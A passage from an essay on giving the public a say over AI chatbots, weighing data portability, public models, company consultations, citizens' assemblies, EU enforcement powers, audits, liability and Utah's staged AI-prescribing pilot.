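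Such a rule would fix the kind of lock-in that kept people on Facebook. It should work better for chatbots than it would have for social networks, because the woman's new chatbot can use her information immediately, whether or not her friends switch too. But the file would contain her medical history, and with one careless click she could give it to a company that wants to sell her something. Sanders and Schneier therefore want people to have explicit control over who receives their data.

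Portability is of little use if every available chatbot makes money in the same way. When Facebook opened to the public in 2006, people had few alternatives to free services that made money from their attention and data. Sanders and Schneier recommend supporting alternatives now, including AI tools from nonprofits such as AllenAI and EleutherAI. Singapore, Indonesia and Switzerland are building public models. Public universities and the national supercomputing center developed Switzerland's model, Apertus, which anyone can use for free, and published its training data and methods.

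Most people will probably not switch to Apertus just to avoid ads. Almost none of Meta's European users chose its ad-free versions, although those cost money. A public model also has to be good enough to compete, so a government would have to keep funding new versions as commercial models improve. A public model may matter more to institutions than to individuals. A Swiss school authority that dislikes a company's terms could run Apertus on its own computers, and no company could later add advertising to it. That would give the pupils' parents, as voters, some influence over an AI system that their children can't easily refuse.

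### What became of the companies' consultations

People who keep using a company's chatbot might still want a say in how it behaves. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both experimented with ways to give the public one. OpenAI's program, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to build prototypes for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

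Anthropic went as far as training a model on public input. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. In some areas, the resulting model's answers were less biased than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own principles, which is evidence that public input doesn't have to make a product worse. But this was an experiment, and Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution without a public vote.

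In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. The interviews took a week, which shows how quickly a company can now consult large numbers of people. But any company would find such answers useful as market research, and the interviews gave users no power to stop a release.

Meta ran larger discussions. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. Landemore lists some of their topics, such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Her list does not include whether to put an assistant into WhatsApp, which Meta did the year after the second forum.

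Landemore, who also helps design citizens' assemblies for governments, proposes doing all of this on a much larger scale, in three stages:

- AI systems would ask as many people as possible what AI should do and never do, and combine the answers into a draft within months.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the text.

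If AI developed too fast for the later stages to happen, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore admits that this draft would have limited legitimacy, partly because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The models that combined the answers might also distort them. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with a survey covering 88 countries. Some models gave answers that were more secular or more individualist than those of any country surveyed.

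The plan relies too much on the number of participants. A random sample of 1,000 people is usually enough to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points. If 100 million people volunteer their answers, the error can be much larger, because those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Landemore would break the results down by region, which helps, but it doesn't bring in people who never use a chatbot. In the student experiment, non-users liked TikTok much less than users did, so leaving out non-users could change the outcome.

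Facebook's votes failed because management set a turnout threshold that users could not meet and was free to ignore any result below it. A consultation of a billion people would solve the turnout problem, but companies could still ignore the result. Landemore expects her global constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. That may help over decades. To give users a say sooner, a company could promise in advance to adopt whatever a random sample of them decided on a particular question, such as whether a chatbot's ads may draw on past conversations. An outside body would choose the sample and write the question. No large developer has made such a promise.

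### Citizens' assemblies with and without power

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate, and recommend or decide a policy. Landemore leaves the last stage of her plan to governments because companies can't give an assembly official standing. Justin Rosenstein, an early product leader at Facebook, wants assemblies to set binding goals for AI and experts accountable to the citizens to work out how to achieve them.

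Rosenstein (2026), in *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported "citizen panels helping set AI rules". Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes another figure he quotes, that 79% worry the government has no plan for job losses from AI, but it doesn't include the question about panels. His wording, "helping set" rules, also describes much less power than the binding authority he wants, so the poll doesn't show that two thirds of Americans would support giving panels that authority. Rosenstein also founded a nonprofit that builds tools for this kind of democracy.

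The record of real assemblies is more useful, and Ireland's is the one usually cited as a success. In 2017, 64% of a 99-member assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly had no power to change the law. Politicians took up its advice, and voters made the decision in the referendum.

France's assembly on climate was promised more influence but had a worse result. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron said its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The 150 members made 149 proposals, and the government watered down many of them. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members later graded the government on how far it had followed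 their proposals, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

A few governments have made firmer commitments to act on an assembly's recommendations. British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly of 160 residents recommended, and did so in 2005. About 58% voted for the recommended system, but the government had required 60%, so the province kept the old one. In the Polish city of Gdańsk, the mayor promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of an assembly supported, and the city adopted its first assembly's advice on flooding.

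Paris has a permanent assembly that drafts proposals together with legislators, as Claudia Chwalisz describes in an essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had helped write. Joint drafting gives residents less power than the mayor of Gdańsk offered, but politicians find it harder to ignore a text they have worked on themselves.

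These cases suggest that the promise a government makes beforehand matters more than how well the assembly deliberates. They also suggest starting with narrow questions. A mayor can promise to follow advice on flood defenses without knowing what it will be, but hardly any government would promise to follow advice on AI in general. It might promise to follow advice on whether schools can use software to grade essays, or whether a public hospital can record consultations. No such assembly ever considered a comparable question about social media, such as whether 13-year-olds should have a feed.

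Assemblies have discussed AI in Taiwan, Britain and Belgium, according to Rosenstein, though they produced only recommendations. Taiwan also uses an online platform to sort people's opinions and look for agreement. The platform has hosted deliberations on 26 national issues, and more than 80% led to government action, according to Noema's *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*. That share is impressive, but "action" can mean anything from a new law to a small adjustment, and officials may have picked issues on which they already wanted to act. California is now using a similar platform, Engaged California, to ask residents about AI and work, according to Gardels.

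### New legal powers, a voluntary accord and an election

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). When Facebook was spreading, no American agency could inspect its feed or keep it off the market over the feed's effects on people.

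How much the Commission's powers help depends on what it can find out. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI safety, both rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. A company chooses how to test its model and defines which behavior counts as harmful. The Commission can now check these assessments, but it will usually start from the company's account.

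At the national level, the United States has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. President Trump and the companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire their auditors before those standards are set.

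An audit under the accord could still uncover something that would otherwise have stayed in internal emails, as Meta's targets for time spent did for years. If a company broke a public promise, the FTC might also treat that as deceiving consumers. But the voluntary accord is considerably weaker than a law, because a company can leave it and Congress did not set its terms.

American voters had a chance to express a view on AI in November's midterm elections. Reisman (2026), in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, reads the results as a "mandate" to change course on AI, because voters chose leaders who they thought would regulate AI and data centers more firmly. After the Democrats won, some investors worried that the result would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

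An election result is not a clear mandate on AI, since a voter who picked a Democrat because of grocery prices also got that candidate's views on AI, whatever they were. In Blue Rose Research's polling from early in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. It may well have climbed further by November, but an election would still have combined it with every other issue. A local vote on a single data center is easier to interpret because it concerns one decision. Even then, residents may be objecting to the noise and the electricity bills rather than to AI, and the company can build the center elsewhere and offer the same chatbot to the same people.

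### Outside audits, access for researchers and liability

Belli co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the effects of its algorithms. In 2017, he writes, companies had begun to let outside researchers see internal data, but in the United States they could withdraw the access whenever they liked. They did:

- In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads.
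- In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.
- In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

The EU's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to give researchers access to data. Belli thinks chatbots need outside audits too and will be harder to audit than feeds. Researchers can collect the public posts that a platform recommends, but only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can use test accounts to ask a chatbot dangerous questions, but that won't show them how it talks to a lonely teenager after six months. To learn that, they would have to persuade teenagers to donate their conversations, or a law would have to make the company share them with names removed.

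Belli's model for a better system is European food law. The business that sells a food is responsible for its safety, but the law defines "safe", and public inspectors take their own samples. For chatbots, a legislature might define which responses to a user who mentions suicide are unacceptable, and inspectors would then test for them. Having the regulator assign the auditors would also help, since a company that picks its own can pick a lenient one.

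When audits miss something, people can sue. Sanders and Schneier mention a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Insurers have started to cover this kind of liability, which could matter more than the payment because insurers who pay for chatbots' mistakes would have a reason to demand tests, like the fire insurers behind America's wiring code.

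Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to lawsuits over chatbots than it was to lawsuits against social media companies, because a chatbot composes its own answers, but courts have not settled the question. Lawsuits will still be slow, and they work better for harms that are easy to prove. The passenger could prove what he had lost, but a student who reasons a little worse because she relied on a chatbot for years would find it very hard to prove that harm.

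### Permission in stages

Utah is trying an arrangement that starts checking much earlier. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not seen a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a sample each week. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

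These stages are more likely to catch frequent mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it makes none with the first 100 patients, so the first stage could easily miss the problem. The chance that it makes none with 500 patients is under 1%. But if it makes a serious mistake with only one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that all 500 prescriptions will look fine.

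That is probably good enough for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause a rash. A state would want far more patients in the early stages for heart drugs. It would also need to decide beforehand how many mistakes would stop the AI from moving to the next stage, and who could send it back a stage. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a mistake could do more damage.

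Facebook also grew in stages, from one campus to the next, but the company alone decided when to move on, and it wanted growth. With a staged permit, a public authority makes that decision. This considerably eases the Collingridge dilemma, because officials can see evidence of a technology's effects before it has spread, while it is still easy to stop. Stopping in Utah would affect a few hundred acne patients, far fewer people than a TikTok ban would have.

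Staged permission works best when the state already controls the activity, as it does with prescriptions. General chatbots need no license, and more than a billion people already use them. State officials grant permits without a public vote, though Utah's voters can replace the government those officials answer to. A state could add an assembly to decide what the officials should measure, such as whether patients mind never speaking to a doctor.

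### Objections to a larger public role

All of this takes time, and delay can lead to deaths. If an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a two-year debate about whether to allow it would result in 2,000 more deaths. People can also lose income during the delay if AI would have made them more productive. Supporters of public control sometimes overlook these harms.

How much people lose by waiting depends on the use, however, and staged permission keeps the loss small. At 25 prescriptions a day, Utah's acne system would pass its 500th patient in 20 days, and patients would get treatment from the start. Many people also say they would accept some delay. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted government rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, according to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation.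 Respondents might have answered differently if Gallup had told them what they could lose from slower development. An assembly could hear about those losses, and it might well decide to go faster for a drug or a diagnostic tool.

A voter can judge whether a landlord should be able to reject tenants by algorithm without knowing how a language model works, much as jurors can decide a medical case after hearing from doctors. So most people's limited knowledge of AI, another objection to giving them a say, need not prevent them from making decisions about it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 American adults briefings on proposed AI rules and the strongest arguments for and against them, all reviewed by experts from each side. Even after hearing the case against one proposal, 74% supported it, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Support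 for the same proposal had been 81% a year earlier, so opinion can also change, and the people who write the briefings have a lot of influence.

That makes it tempting for companies to take over the process. Facebook's channels supplied most of the comments in India's consultation on Free Basics, and an AI company could now generate millions of comments that all read differently. Open consultations are becoming a poor way to measure opinion. A company can't flood an assembly chosen by lot, but it can lobby over who runs the assembly, which experts speak and what question the members answer. Landemore's first stage is especially easy for companies to influence, because their own models would ask the questions and summarize the answers. Publishing the raw answers and letting several independent groups summarize them would help, but Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think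 tank, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

The last objection, that one country's restraint merely moves AI elsewhere, is much weaker than it sounds for many decisions about deployment. A patient in Salt Lake City gets a prescription under Utah's rules wherever the company trained its model. Meta can't escape the Commission's order by relocating, because its European WhatsApp users would still be in Europe. Rules on deployment also don't have to favor local companies. Ribera noted that half the companies that complained about Meta were American.

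The objection is much stronger for building the most powerful systems. Landemore cites an essay that puts Europe's share of the world's computing power at 5%. The EU can decide what its residents' chatbots may do. But if it forbade its companies to let AI design new AI, companies in America and China could continue, and Europeans would still face any resulting danger. A public decision on whether AI may design new AI would need to bind the few countries where the work takes place.
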